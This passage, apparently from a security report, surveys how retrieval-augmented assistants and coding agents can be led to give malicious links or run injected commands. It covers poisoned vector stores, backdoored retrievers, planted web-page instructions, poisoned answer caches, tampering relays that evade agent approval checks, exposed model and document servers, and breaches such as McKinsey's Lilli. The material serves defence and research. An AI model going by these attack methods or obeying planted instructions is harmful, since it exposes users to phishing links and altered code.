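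Forged vectors can also match questions that the intruder hasn't predicted. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, placed them near the centre of the stored vectors, where there are almost no genuine entries. If documents are scattered at random around a centre, the squared distance between two of them is, on average, twice the squared distance from a document to the centre. With few dimensions, some documents will still be close neighbours by chance, but with hundreds, most distances stay near the average, so a vector at the centre is closer to a typical document than any other document is. A central vector also turns out to be closer to many questions than any genuine document is.

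Placing forged entries at a single centre worked only moderately well, because real collections cover many subjects. When forged entries made up about 1% of the index, they filled roughly 30% of the top ten places. Li and colleagues then sorted the genuine vectors into more than 3,000 groups and put forged entries at the centre of each. This raised the share to 65–81% on HotpotQA, whose questions require more than one document, and to 30–58% on MS MARCO, which is built from web searches.

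An attacker who couldn't read the target's vectors but had the same embedding model could still calculate useful positions from public collections of questions. This attack took more than 30% of the top ten results on ten of fourteen datasets. It did poorly on the other four, where the questions closely resembled the documents.

These figures count places in a result list, so they don't measure how often the planted text reached an answer. One per cent of a 300,000-entry index is also 3,000 entries, far more than an intruder needs to intercept only password questions. That intruder could instead edit the existing article.

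### Early tests of planted text

*Not what you've signed up for* tested indirect prompt injection in 2023 on Bing Chat, an assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers hid instructions in a web page's code and opened the page in Microsoft's Edge browser, where a sidebar let Bing Chat read it. Bing Chat then told the user that they had won a gift card and needed to verify their account to claim it. In another test, it presented a malicious link as an urgent browser update. The instructions told it to persuade the user but did not say how, so the assistant added the time pressure itself.

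These were individual demonstrations without success rates. The researchers also opened the pages themselves as local files, so the planted text did not have to rank in search results.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested how planted passages compete with genuine ones. Its attack added five passages for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the method works only when the system retrieves more planted passages than correct ones. The standard setup retrieves only five passages at a time, so the five planted ones can be all the model reads.

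Jiang and colleagues poisoned the product database behind their shopping assistant to make it give toxic answers, and tested each version of the database with 50 questions. When the planted text was openly toxic, the attack succeeded 78% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4. With milder text, which an automated scorer rated low in toxicity, it succeeded 84% and 100% of the time. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's safety restrictions, which caught some of the openly toxic text. The experiment did not involve links, but the milder text is the closer comparison to a false web address, which is not offensive either.

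Getting a passage retrieved does not guarantee that the model will cite it. Kuppa and colleagues simulated a search provider that rewrote a source it favoured, and sampled five GPT-3.5 Turbo answers to each of 70 questions. The favoured source's citation score rose from 0 to 33 in one category and from 1.9 to 24 in another, but fell from 12.2 to 12 in the category where the attack failed. The units are unclear because the paper defines the score as a percentage change in citations, which cannot be calculated from a starting value of zero, yet reports separate scores before and after the attack. The scores are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

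### Planted links and backdoored retrievers

Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested whether a planted instruction could make a model add a link to its answer, advertise a service or refuse to answer the question. They first gave three small open models ten passages at a time, one of which contained the instruction, and varied the instruction's position and wording. Averaged over the three tasks, Llama-3-8B followed the instruction up to 91% of the time, but Vicuna-7B never exceeded 27%. The instruction worked best when its passage was near the top of the list.

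Next, they compared two ways of getting the passage retrieved so that the system would include a harmful link in its answer to any question about Alzheimer's disease.

The poisoned store contained a small number of added passages about the disease, each with the instruction. The backdoored retriever needed only one planted document, but the victim also had to fine-tune the retriever on a dataset from the attacker, in which some examples paired questions about Alzheimer's with that document. The training changed only the part of the retriever that embeds questions, so it moved those questions' vectors towards the document's fixed vector. The forger in the two-number example instead places the false page at the question's position.

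The table shows how often the link appeared in the answer when the retriever returned five passages.

| Model | Poisoned store, 3,633 documents | Backdoored retriever, 3,633 documents | Poisoned store, over 5 million documents | Backdoored retriever, over 5 million documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 32% | 35% | 37% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 99% | 61% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 100% | 61% | 100% |

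The backdoor helped most in the large collection, where planted passages faced more competition. There, a planted passage ranked first for 17% of questions with the poisoned store and 99% with the backdoor. The gap was wider for nutrition, a broad topic targeted to advertise a food service, where the figures were 6% and 98%.

The backdoor did not always outperform the poisoned store. With ten passages from the small collection, both methods got the link into 95% of Llama-3's answers, and the poisoned store did slightly better with Vicuna, at 19% against 17%. Retrieval was no longer the obstacle in this setting, and the result depended on whether the model followed the instruction.

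Poisoning a document store requires only a way to submit documents, whereas the backdoor in this experiment also required the victim to accept a training dataset and train the retriever on it. An intruder who already had access to the server might instead replace the retriever's files. Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the change, because on unrelated questions in the small collection, the backdoored retriever's first result was relevant 51% of the time, compared with 52% for a retriever fine-tuned on clean data.

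A newer attack alters the retriever and leaves the documents unchanged. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tested it on a retriever used by a search agent, a model that reads some results, writes a new query and searches again. When the user's question contained the word "author", the retriever returned an existing page about Pavia Cathedral. For 99.8% to 100% of these questions, the page was among the top three results in every round of searching, even though the agent kept changing its queries. Without the trigger word, the page appeared in at least one round for less than 3% of questions.

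To hijack a link this way, an attacker would need the collection to already contain a page with a useful address. They might find one in an index of the public web, but are less likely to find one among a bank's help articles. The page also has to seem relevant to the question. The cathedral page didn't, and the quality of the agent's answers fell sharply.

Xu and colleagues made another version that pushed useful evidence out of the results. They tried to remove its backdoor by fine-tuning the retriever on clean examples, but the backdoor survived, as some backdoors in language models do.

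Retriever backdoors have also affected software written with AI help. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found that a backdoored retriever selected the attacker's code up to fifteen times as often as under ordinary poisoning. The language model then produced vulnerable code nearly twice as often.

### Do the older results hold for newer models?

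The 97% success rate in *PoisonedRAG* looks high compared with later tests. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the same attack succeeded 73% of the time on Natural Questions with Llama3-8B. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of questions and planted three or five of the ten retrieved passages. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 68% to 87% of the time with Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, but only 22% to 40% with GPT-4o.

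With altered system prompts, by contrast, the more capable models were at least as easy to mislead. The difference may arise because GPT-4o treats retrieved passages as evidence but the system prompt as instructions. It may also have learned the right answers to many general-knowledge questions in training, making it less likely to accept a false passage. *KEPo* (2026) attacked systems that retrieve from a graph of linked facts, testing models including Gemini and Claude 4. It attributes the variation in its success rates to differences in how models handle conflicts between retrieved information and what they learned in training.

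If prior knowledge is the reason, it protects the bank's customer less. A model may know the bank's main web address, but it probably hasn't memorised the current password reset page, which is the kind of detail it uses retrieval to find. An attacker can also explain away a conflict with what the model already knows. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes attacks that plant a single document, which acknowledges the old answer, gives an invented reason for the change and attributes the new answer to an authority. A notice that the reset page has moved would fit this pattern. However, the study tested only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

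Jiao and colleagues also tested GPT-5, but only with their defence switched on. The attacks succeeded 0% to 13% of the time, with no undefended figure for comparison. GPT-5 and GPT-4o are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and these experiments used planted false facts rather than planted links. The older results therefore show that the attack works, but not how often a current assistant would pass on a planted link.

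### Rerankers

Many systems add a second ranking step. A retriever quickly picks candidates, then a slower model, the reranker, reads each one alongside the question and chooses which ones the language model will see. Because the reranker reads the text, it can reject a forged entry whose vector matches the question but whose text doesn't. This does not protect against a well-written help page with the wrong address.

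Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a reranker on harmless documents from the same field and found that it blocked many existing attacks. The success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* method fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. An attack that used one planted document per question fell from 85.8% to 3.0%, and plain injected instructions fell from 67.2% to 2.4%. Part of this protection came from appending the target question to every candidate, which removed the ranking advantage that many planted passages gain by including it.

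How much reranking helps depends on how the attacker writes. The same paper presents a stronger attack, which uses focused, encyclopedia-like prose and changes about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested passages optimised to keep their original meaning. Reranking reduced the share that reached the top ten only from 84.6% to 73.2%, and larger rerankers reduced it to about 68%.

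The reranker was not compromised in any of these tests. An intruder who altered it could override the results of an uncompromised retriever, because the reranker makes the final selection of what the model reads. But the reranker can only promote pages that the retriever returned, so the intruder would still need a false page among them.

### Poisoned answer caches

Some applications save money by storing finished answers in a semantic cache and reusing them when another user asks a similar question. The cache compares the new question's embedding with those of earlier questions. If it finds a close enough match, the user gets the stored answer and the model doesn't run. With a similarity threshold of 0.95, for example, questions with the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would count as the same.

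An intruder who can write to the cache can replace the stored answer to a common question with one that contains a malicious link. Everyone who asks a similar question then gets the altered answer until the entry expires. As with altered post-processing code, the model cannot remove the link.

An outsider can poison a cache without breaking into it. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) describes an attacker who sends a question that means something different from the victim's but has a colliding embedding. The application caches the answer and later returns it to the victim. The attack works only when users share a cache. The paper also found that collisions prepared against one embedding model could work against others.

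*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that attackers' questions tend to combine a reworded version of the victim's question with extra material that produces the malicious answer. Its defence checks the question's text for that extra material. Against three kinds of attack, it blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned entries and wrongly rejected 5% of legitimate ones. *LaCache* (2026) reports that its defence completely blocked one attack variant, in which the attacker's question contains injected instructions.

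These defences check for suspicious questions, so they cannot detect when an intruder edits the cache directly and changes only the answer to an ordinary customer's question.

### Defences that tolerate some bad passages

A system can also accept that some retrieved passages will be false and try to answer correctly anyway. One approach is to have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. In the simplest version, a majority vote over *k* passages, of which *m* are planted, gives the right answer if:

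k − m > m

This assumes that every honest passage contains the right answer. With ten passages, the vote withstands up to four planted ones.

RobustRAG, a method from 2024, combines separate answers in a similar way but with more elaborate rules. ReliabilityRAG looks for a large set of passages that don't contradict each other. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages bear on the question before it answers. Jiao and colleagues compared all three with their own method, GuardRAG, which is based on the assumption that planted passages resemble each other because they all support the same false claim. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by similarity. It treats groups as more suspicious if they are large, tightly packed and relevant to the question, and discards the most suspicious group of three or more passages.

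The table gives the range of attack success rates over the three sets of questions.

| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted passages | GPT-4o, 5 planted passages | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted passages | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22–32% | 23–40% | 68–74% | 77–87% |
| RobustRAG | 24–30% | 30–37% | 20–33% | 62–76% |
| InstructRAG | 22–27% | 78–87% | 34–44% | 80% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 14–20% | 37–46% | 12–18% | 30–48% |
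| GuardRAG | 0–12% | 0–8% | 3–12% | 2–8% |

The three older defences weakened as the number of planted passages rose from three to five. With GPT-4o and five planted passages, InstructRAG was much worse than no defence. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without each defence. Some defences stopped certain attacks but introduced the attacker's answer where it had not appeared without the defence. An overall success rate does not show these new failures.

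GuardRAG did well in its creators' tests, but it relies on planted passages being similar to one another. When an attacker used feedback from the defence to make five planted passages less alike, the attack's success rate rose to 23%. The method can also mistake agreement among legitimate passages for an attack. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrased versions of correct passages and no planted ones, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. GuardRAG might therefore treat several help articles that repeat the bank's genuine reset address as an attack.

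Many other published filters may have performed well in tests because of how researchers built the planted passages. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight had used planted passages containing the target question word for word. They then deleted the question from the passages released with *PoisonedRAG* and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of them, but the share that one published filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. An intruder who edits a genuine help article does not need to insert the question, so the 76% miss rate is more relevant here.

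These methods face a more basic problem with the bank's assistant, because only one article may contain the reset address. If an intruder changes that article, the other nine retrieved passages could all be unaltered and still contain no competing address. Clop and Teglia similarly note that answering from each passage separately works poorly when only one document holds the answer. GuardRAG would not remove the altered article either, unless it happened to be grouped with at least two others.

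An intruder who controls the retriever or the reranker can choose the whole result list. If all ten passages give the false address, *m* equals *k* and the vote for it is unanimous. GuardRAG might discard all ten if they formed one group, leaving the model to answer from memory. But it removes only one group, so the intruder could supply two sets of passages that give the same address but otherwise have little in common. Jiao and colleagues tested a limited version of this by splitting five planted passages into groups of three and two. The filter still caught 99% of them, but both groups were about the same question and the attacker did not control the other five results.

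Neither study was designed to stop an intruder with that much control. Jiao and colleagues assume the attacker can add only a limited number of passages, and Kumar and Sahaym explicitly exclude changes to the retriever's weights and any tampering with the index beyond adding documents.

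## Measurements of relays and exposed servers in use

The experiments described so far assume that an attacker already controls part of the backend. Researchers have also started to measure how often outsiders have that control in practice. They buy access to relays and examine the responses, and they scan the internet for model servers and document stores that anyone can edit.

### Why encryption does not protect an answer from a relay

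Applications connect to models over TLS, the encryption that also protects ordinary websites. TLS secures the connection between two endpoints and verifies that the application has reached the address in its settings. If the operator has set that address to a relay, one encrypted connection ends at the relay and another begins, so questions and answers are readable at the relay.

The relay reads this traffic with the operator's permission, whereas an eavesdropper on the network would have to break the encryption or forge a certificate. Stricter certificate checks don't help, because they only confirm that the application is connected to the right relay.

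Luo and colleagues call the resulting weakness the response-path integrity gap. They split a response, r, into two parts:

r = (x, c)

Here x is the text for a person to read, and c is the part an agent acts on, such as a command or a file edit. The agent can assume that the model produced c on a direct connection, but with a relay in between, it would need to check. Current agents don't check, so if the relay substitutes a different command in a valid format, the agent runs it. This vulnerability exists even with an honest relay, because only the operator's good conduct prevents a substitution. Fixing it would require a signature from the model provider or, as in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a relay running inside secure hardware.

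This definition leaves out x, where a hijacked link usually appears. The bank's customer still has much the same problem as the agent, because they can at least look at the address before opening it but can't check that the model wrote it.

Adding a relay is easy. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay, and found 25 in which a user might want to choose where the traffic goes. Of these, 23 let users supply their own address or credentials. This count does not measure how many people send their traffic through a third party.

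### Injected code, substituted models and altered links

A relay can inject code by adding or changing a command that an agent will run. It can substitute a cheaper model under the advertised name. It can also alter a link in the text that a person reads. Each kind of tampering needs its own test, and a relay that passes one may fail another.

Two studies tested relays that the public can sign up for: Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, and Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*. Luo and colleagues instead ran a malicious relay of their own to see how much harm it could do, as did Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

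| Study | Relays | Injected code | Substituted models | Altered links in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 428 in use | Looked for it | Did not look | Did not look |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 in use | Looked for it | Looked for differences in accuracy that substitution could cause | Looked for suspicious addresses in answers about code and software set-up |
| Luo and colleagues | Their own | Planted it | Not tested | Not tested |
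| Fu and colleagues | Their own | Planted it | Not tested | Not tested |

### The study of 428 relays

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected another 400 free relays from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a detailed account of the paper, describes how they tested each one:

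1. They registered an account and obtained credentials.
2. They ran a coding agent through the relay, in an isolated environment, on tasks that normally lead to commands, software installations and file edits.
3. They executed every command that came back and watched for network connections, changed files and unexpected processes.
4. A separate analysis agent sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, potentially malicious and confirmed malicious.

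They also exposed planted credentials to the relays, including keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

Nine relays, one paid and eight free, replaced a command or a software package with one that an attacker controlled. One of the free relays did so only after it had handled 50 requests, and another only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval on a project written in Rust or Go. Seventeen free relays received an AWS key that someone later used, and one free relay emptied the test wallet.

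The credential results are harder to attribute to particular relays. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) notes that a relay may forward traffic to other relays, so a key could have leaked further along the chain.

Nine is probably an undercount even for this sample. A relay that waits for 50 requests before tampering would pass a test of ten, and others may have had conditions that the tests never met. A relay that left commands alone but changed a link in the accompanying explanation would also have passed. The paper's closest example to link hijacking is a relay that replaces the download address in an installation command, where a program follows the address without the user having to click.

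The sample provides little evidence of how many mainstream services tamper with answers. It came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free relays. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise and invitation-only services and did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM, a popular open-source relay. Even for cheap paid relays, one case in 28 is a weak basis for an estimate. A random sample with the same result would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 18%.

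The study shows that some relay operators, or people who control their systems, rewrite answers for gain. A mainstream relay is technically able to do the same, and an honest operator can lose control of it, as happened when attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026.

### Honest relays with unknown partners

Crosley repeats an example from the paper in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller uses keys pooled by a larger aggregator, which sends its traffic through OpenRouter to the company running the model. The developer chose only the reseller, but all four can read and change the answer.

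To see whether this happens, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy relays on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. Strangers added the decoys to their own relay chains. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 440 coding sessions from 398 projects or machines. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so an attack would have needed only one altered command. The people working in those sessions could not see that their traffic passed through a researcher's decoy.

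In a related test, the researchers leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that relay operators use. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with it. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a relay operator or someone else had used the key.

### What twenty relays delivered

Wu and colleagues chose services more like those an English-speaking developer might find through a web search. All but the earliest services selected had to have an English interface, public prices and a minimum deposit of $15 or less, payable by card or PayPal. Ten charged less than the official price for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, two leading models of 2026, and ten charged the same or more. The researchers tested them in two rounds, 11 to 18 days apart.

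To look for substituted models, the researchers chose 25 questions for each model. The genuine model usually answered these questions correctly, and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed them. The researchers sent each question five times to the relay being tested and five times to the official service. In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten others differed from the official service on at least one model. The difference between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

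Some of the differences were large. One cheap relay's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly. Another relay, which charged the official price, matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but fell about 25 percentage points behind in the second. Some of its second-round answers treated the 2026 Super Bowl as still to come, which suggests an older model. Wu and colleagues do not conclude that any relay substituted a model, because added instructions or changed settings can also lower accuracy.

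Their test could also miss real substitution. In a simulation where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra's, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. Substituting a model cheats the customer but doesn't put an attacker's address in the answer.

The search for injected content is more relevant to malicious links. Wu and colleagues collected 3,332 responses to questions about code and software set-up, and used automatic filters to look for lookalike package names, unexpected web domains, harmful commands and encoded text. The filters flagged 91 responses. The researchers read all 91 and found no injected content.

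From this they calculate an upper limit of 0.09% on the rate of injections that their checks would confirm in this kind of traffic. The limit does not cover malicious content that the filters missed. It also assumes that the responses are independent of one another, which is doubtful because tampered responses might be concentrated in a few relays. Counting relays makes more sense. If 9 in 428 relays tamper, as in Liu's sample, a random selection of 20 would include no tampering relay about two times in three, so the two studies are compatible. Wu's test would also have missed a relay that altered only login links, because none of the questions concerned banking or logins.

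Some relays billed for far more input tokens than the official service did. For one identical question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted more than 4,400. Five relays had surpluses of between 4,200 and 60,000 tokens. A fixed surplus could mean that the relay adds a long system prompt or inflates the count. A hidden system prompt would let a relay steer answers towards chosen links without editing them afterwards. However, the filters found no injected content in responses from any of these five relays.

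Four relays also returned commands in the first round, although the request had barred the model from issuing them. One relay accounted for 24 of the 30 cases, and none recurred in the second round. Wu and colleagues could not determine whether the relay had added the commands or an upstream service had ignored the restriction.

### How much harm a tampering relay could do

In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a relay changed one part of the model's finished response. It then had the same model reword the surrounding text, at the user's expense, so that the style would match.

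They tried this on real fixes for 12 bugs in Django, a widely used framework for building websites, with five models, for a total of 60 cases. The relay tried to insert a security flaw into each fix, and a hidden security check failed in 69.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% without tampering. The public tests passed in only 51.7% of cases, so the paper's introduction can't be right that they passed in all of the cases where the security check failed. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests contained the flaw.

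On Agent Security Bench, the collection of agent tasks that Fogel and colleagues also used, the relay redirected the agent in 89.1% of cases. The rate ranged from 62% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% with MiniMax-M2.5. Malicious instructions placed in the prompt succeeded 42.6% of the time. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since instructions in a prompt work only if the model follows them, which a relay attack doesn't require.

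These figures measure possible harm from a hostile relay, and they depend partly on how well the model can do the underlying task. Swapping a link in a displayed answer is simpler, because the new link always reaches the reader unless the application checks addresses afterwards.

Luo and colleagues argue that nobody can detect such tampering afterwards, but in their own results, a statistical test that compares a batch of responses with the model's normal output flagged 54.2% of the tampered runs. The test could not show which response had changed.

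Fu and colleagues tested whether coding agents would block malicious commands inserted by a relay. They wrote 400 commands and inserted each into three software tasks run in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. In the crudest version, the relay replaced the model's whole response. In subtler versions, it added a command to the genuine response, rewrote the explanation to fit, or generated a new response that blended the malicious command with the original. The agents blocked none of the commands in any version.

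More cautious settings made no difference. Claude Code enforces the read-only limit of its planning mode through instructions to the model, but the relay inserts its command after the model has answered. Some agents use a model to review risky actions, but they sent the review requests through the same relay.

Adding a list of permitted web domains and software packages blocked 31% to 44% of the commands. A reviewing model with its own direct connection blocked 39% to 64%. Liu and colleagues had reported that a similar list stopped all 1,000 of their artificial attack samples. The results probably differ because Liu's samples changed download addresses and package names, which a list can check, whereas Fu's also included harmful edits to files.

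### Model servers that strangers can change

A company that runs its own model may leave the server open to the internet. Most scans have focused on Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to everyone, and it has no built-in login. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), Ollama's developers have repeatedly declined to add a login and advise operators to put a separate access check in front of the server.

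Anyone who can reach such a server can query its models, and insecurestack explains in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* that the same interface also accepts commands to delete a model, download another or create one with any system prompt. If the bank's assistant ran on an open server, a stranger could change what its model does without stealing a password. The author confirmed that deletion works without a login, but only on their own server.

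Estimates of how many servers are open depend heavily on the method. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) covered 15 kinds of software. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, counted every Ollama machine seen over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 formed a persistent core. The security company Rapid7 took a one-day snapshot, as Cornelißen reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

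| Source | Date or period | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | May 2025 (publication) | Public LLM services of 15 kinds | 320,102 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Ollama machines seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers without a login | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama servers listed by Shodan, a search engine for connected devices | Over 25,000 |
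| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

Other scans suggest that the wider problem is growing. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports a Censys finding that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which required a login at the web interface.

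Rapid7's scan is the best evidence that strangers write to these servers as well as read from them. On 4,209 of the 7,675 servers, or 54.8%, the list of installed models contained traces of outsiders. Some servers had models whose names looked like markers left by a visitor, and 1,817 had models downloaded from a bare IP address. Adding a model doesn't change the one an application already uses, so these traces don't show that anyone received a false answer.

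*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks, starting in late October 2026. The first malicious request came within five hours. Many visitors seem to want free computing power. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was installed, and only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything. But the decoys had no customers, so they offered little to an attacker who wanted to mislead people.

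It is also unclear how many open servers have customers. insecurestack notes that an outsider cannot tell a student's project from a server that handles a regulated company's data. In SentinelLABS's count, 56% of the machines were on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet connections.

### Document stores without a login

Vector databases hold the passages and embeddings that a retrieval system uses to answer questions. In April 2025, UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 databases on the public internet running Chroma, a popular vector database product. Chroma does not require a login by default, and 406 of the databases returned data without one. Most contained little more than experiments, but some appeared to supply working chatbots, including several with details of rental properties in and around India.

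UpGuard also built a demonstration of the attack that would affect the bank's customer. It deleted correct documents from a Chroma database and added ones that sent users to resources an attacker controlled. The company does not report trying to change any of the 406 databases it found, so that number is an estimate of how many could be edited.

Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-45829* describes a flaw that lets an attacker take over a Chroma server before it checks who is connecting, so turning on the login would not have protected every server. About 73% of the Chroma servers exposed to the internet were running an affected version when the flaw became public.

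For other products, researchers have published examples but no counts. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes an open Qdrant database containing more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. Orca Security found a database of customer support tickets that included working passwords for accounts on other companies' services. Both were looking for leaked data, and neither reported checking whether anyone had altered the stored documents or their links.

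In January 2017, according to LeakIX, criminals wiped more than 27,000 open databases running MongoDB, a general-purpose product, and demanded ransoms. An owner soon notices an empty database, but one changed web address in a help article could go unnoticed until a customer complains.

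## Case reports of breached AI applications

Scans can show that a stranger could edit a server, but not whether anyone has used that access to mislead people. Reports of particular incidents offer better evidence of such misuse. For each incident, it helps to ask how the intruder got in, what they could write to, whether the application's answers changed, and whether users received malicious links. These are easy to confuse because a case where an intruder could have changed an assistant's advice is almost as newsworthy as one where the intruder did.

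### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal assistant called Lilli, which answers employees' questions from the firm's own research. More than 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 staff have adopted it. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent to attack Lilli without a password or inside knowledge. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent gained read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. Paul Price, the startup's founder, told the news site The Stack that the attack used $20 of tokens.

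The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests), 22 of which did not require a login. One of these wrote employees' searches to the database and had an old kind of flaw that allowed SQL injection, a technique in which a visitor sends text that adds commands to the ones a program runs on its database. Lilli's developers had protected the values in each request but not the field names, which the program copied directly into its database command. Each error message revealed more of the command's structure, and after fifteen attempts the agent was receiving live data.

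CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 3.68 million document chunks, the passages that Lilli retrieves to answer from, among the exposed material. The system prompts matter more for link hijacking. McKinsey kept them in the same database, and CodeWall says an intruder could therefore have rewritten them with a single command, without installing any software. The startup describes its tests as verification only and does not claim to have changed a prompt.

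CodeWall counted 95 configurations across 12 types of model, a category that covers both system prompts and other settings. Some later accounts treat all 95 as system prompts. *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reports 95 writable system prompts, and Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, gives the same figure. CodeWall's evidence supports the claim that an intruder could rewrite Lilli's prompts, but not the claim that there were 95 of them.

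CodeWall is also less specific about the documents than the prompts. It wrote that anyone could read the 3.68 million document chunks but did not say whether anyone could edit them. If the chunks were in the production database, the agent's write access presumably covered them too.

Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, told The Stack in 2025 that Lilli searches by meaning and by keyword, sends the results through a commercial reranker and McKinsey's own relevance filter, and writes an answer with citations to the source documents. An attacker who wanted to plant a link could skip these steps by altering the system prompt, whereas a newly planted passage would have to get past all of them. Because Lilli's users expect references to source documents, a false link among them would not look out of place.

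CodeWall wrote to McKinsey on 1 March. The next day, McKinsey closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its post on 9 March, after McKinsey's staff had read and amended it, according to Price. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability to The Stack and said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information.

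This is hard to reconcile with CodeWall's account, in which the agent received live data and read employees' search histories. Both accounts could be true if the agent retrieved only a small amount of material and none of it was client data. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* reports that the security analyst Edward Kiledjian thinks CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but did not clearly distinguish between having access to data and taking it. CodeWall never published its exact requests, so outsiders cannot confirm the row counts or every step of the attack. D'Angelo points this out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, but he thinks the public record supports the general outline of the incident.

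McKinsey's statement includes a finding about who read the data, but it does not mention whether anyone had edited a prompt or a document before CodeWall arrived. Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. The investigators may well have checked for earlier edits. If they did not, the repairs would have left any such edits in place, because closing an endpoint does not undo them.

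CodeWall exaggerates when it writes that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The request to modify it would pass through a web server, and many databases can record changes, so either might hold a trace. McKinsey's investigators must have had some records to work from. CodeWall is right that a tool watching for altered files would miss the edit, since no file changes. On the public evidence, an outsider could have rewritten Lilli's instructions, but nobody has shown that one did.

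### Grok's altered prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people who mention it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said in a statement on X the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

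xAI did not name the person or describe a break-in, so the change could have come from an employee or from an intruder with stolen access.

The false or irrelevant answers concerned politics, and xAI reported no malicious links. An instruction to give customers a certain web address would have reached the model by the same route, but it would have been much harder to notice. People spotted the change to Grok quickly because its replies were public and unrelated to the questions. A bank's assistant answers in private, and a false reset address would look relevant to a customer who had asked for one.

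### Two compromises of LiteLLM

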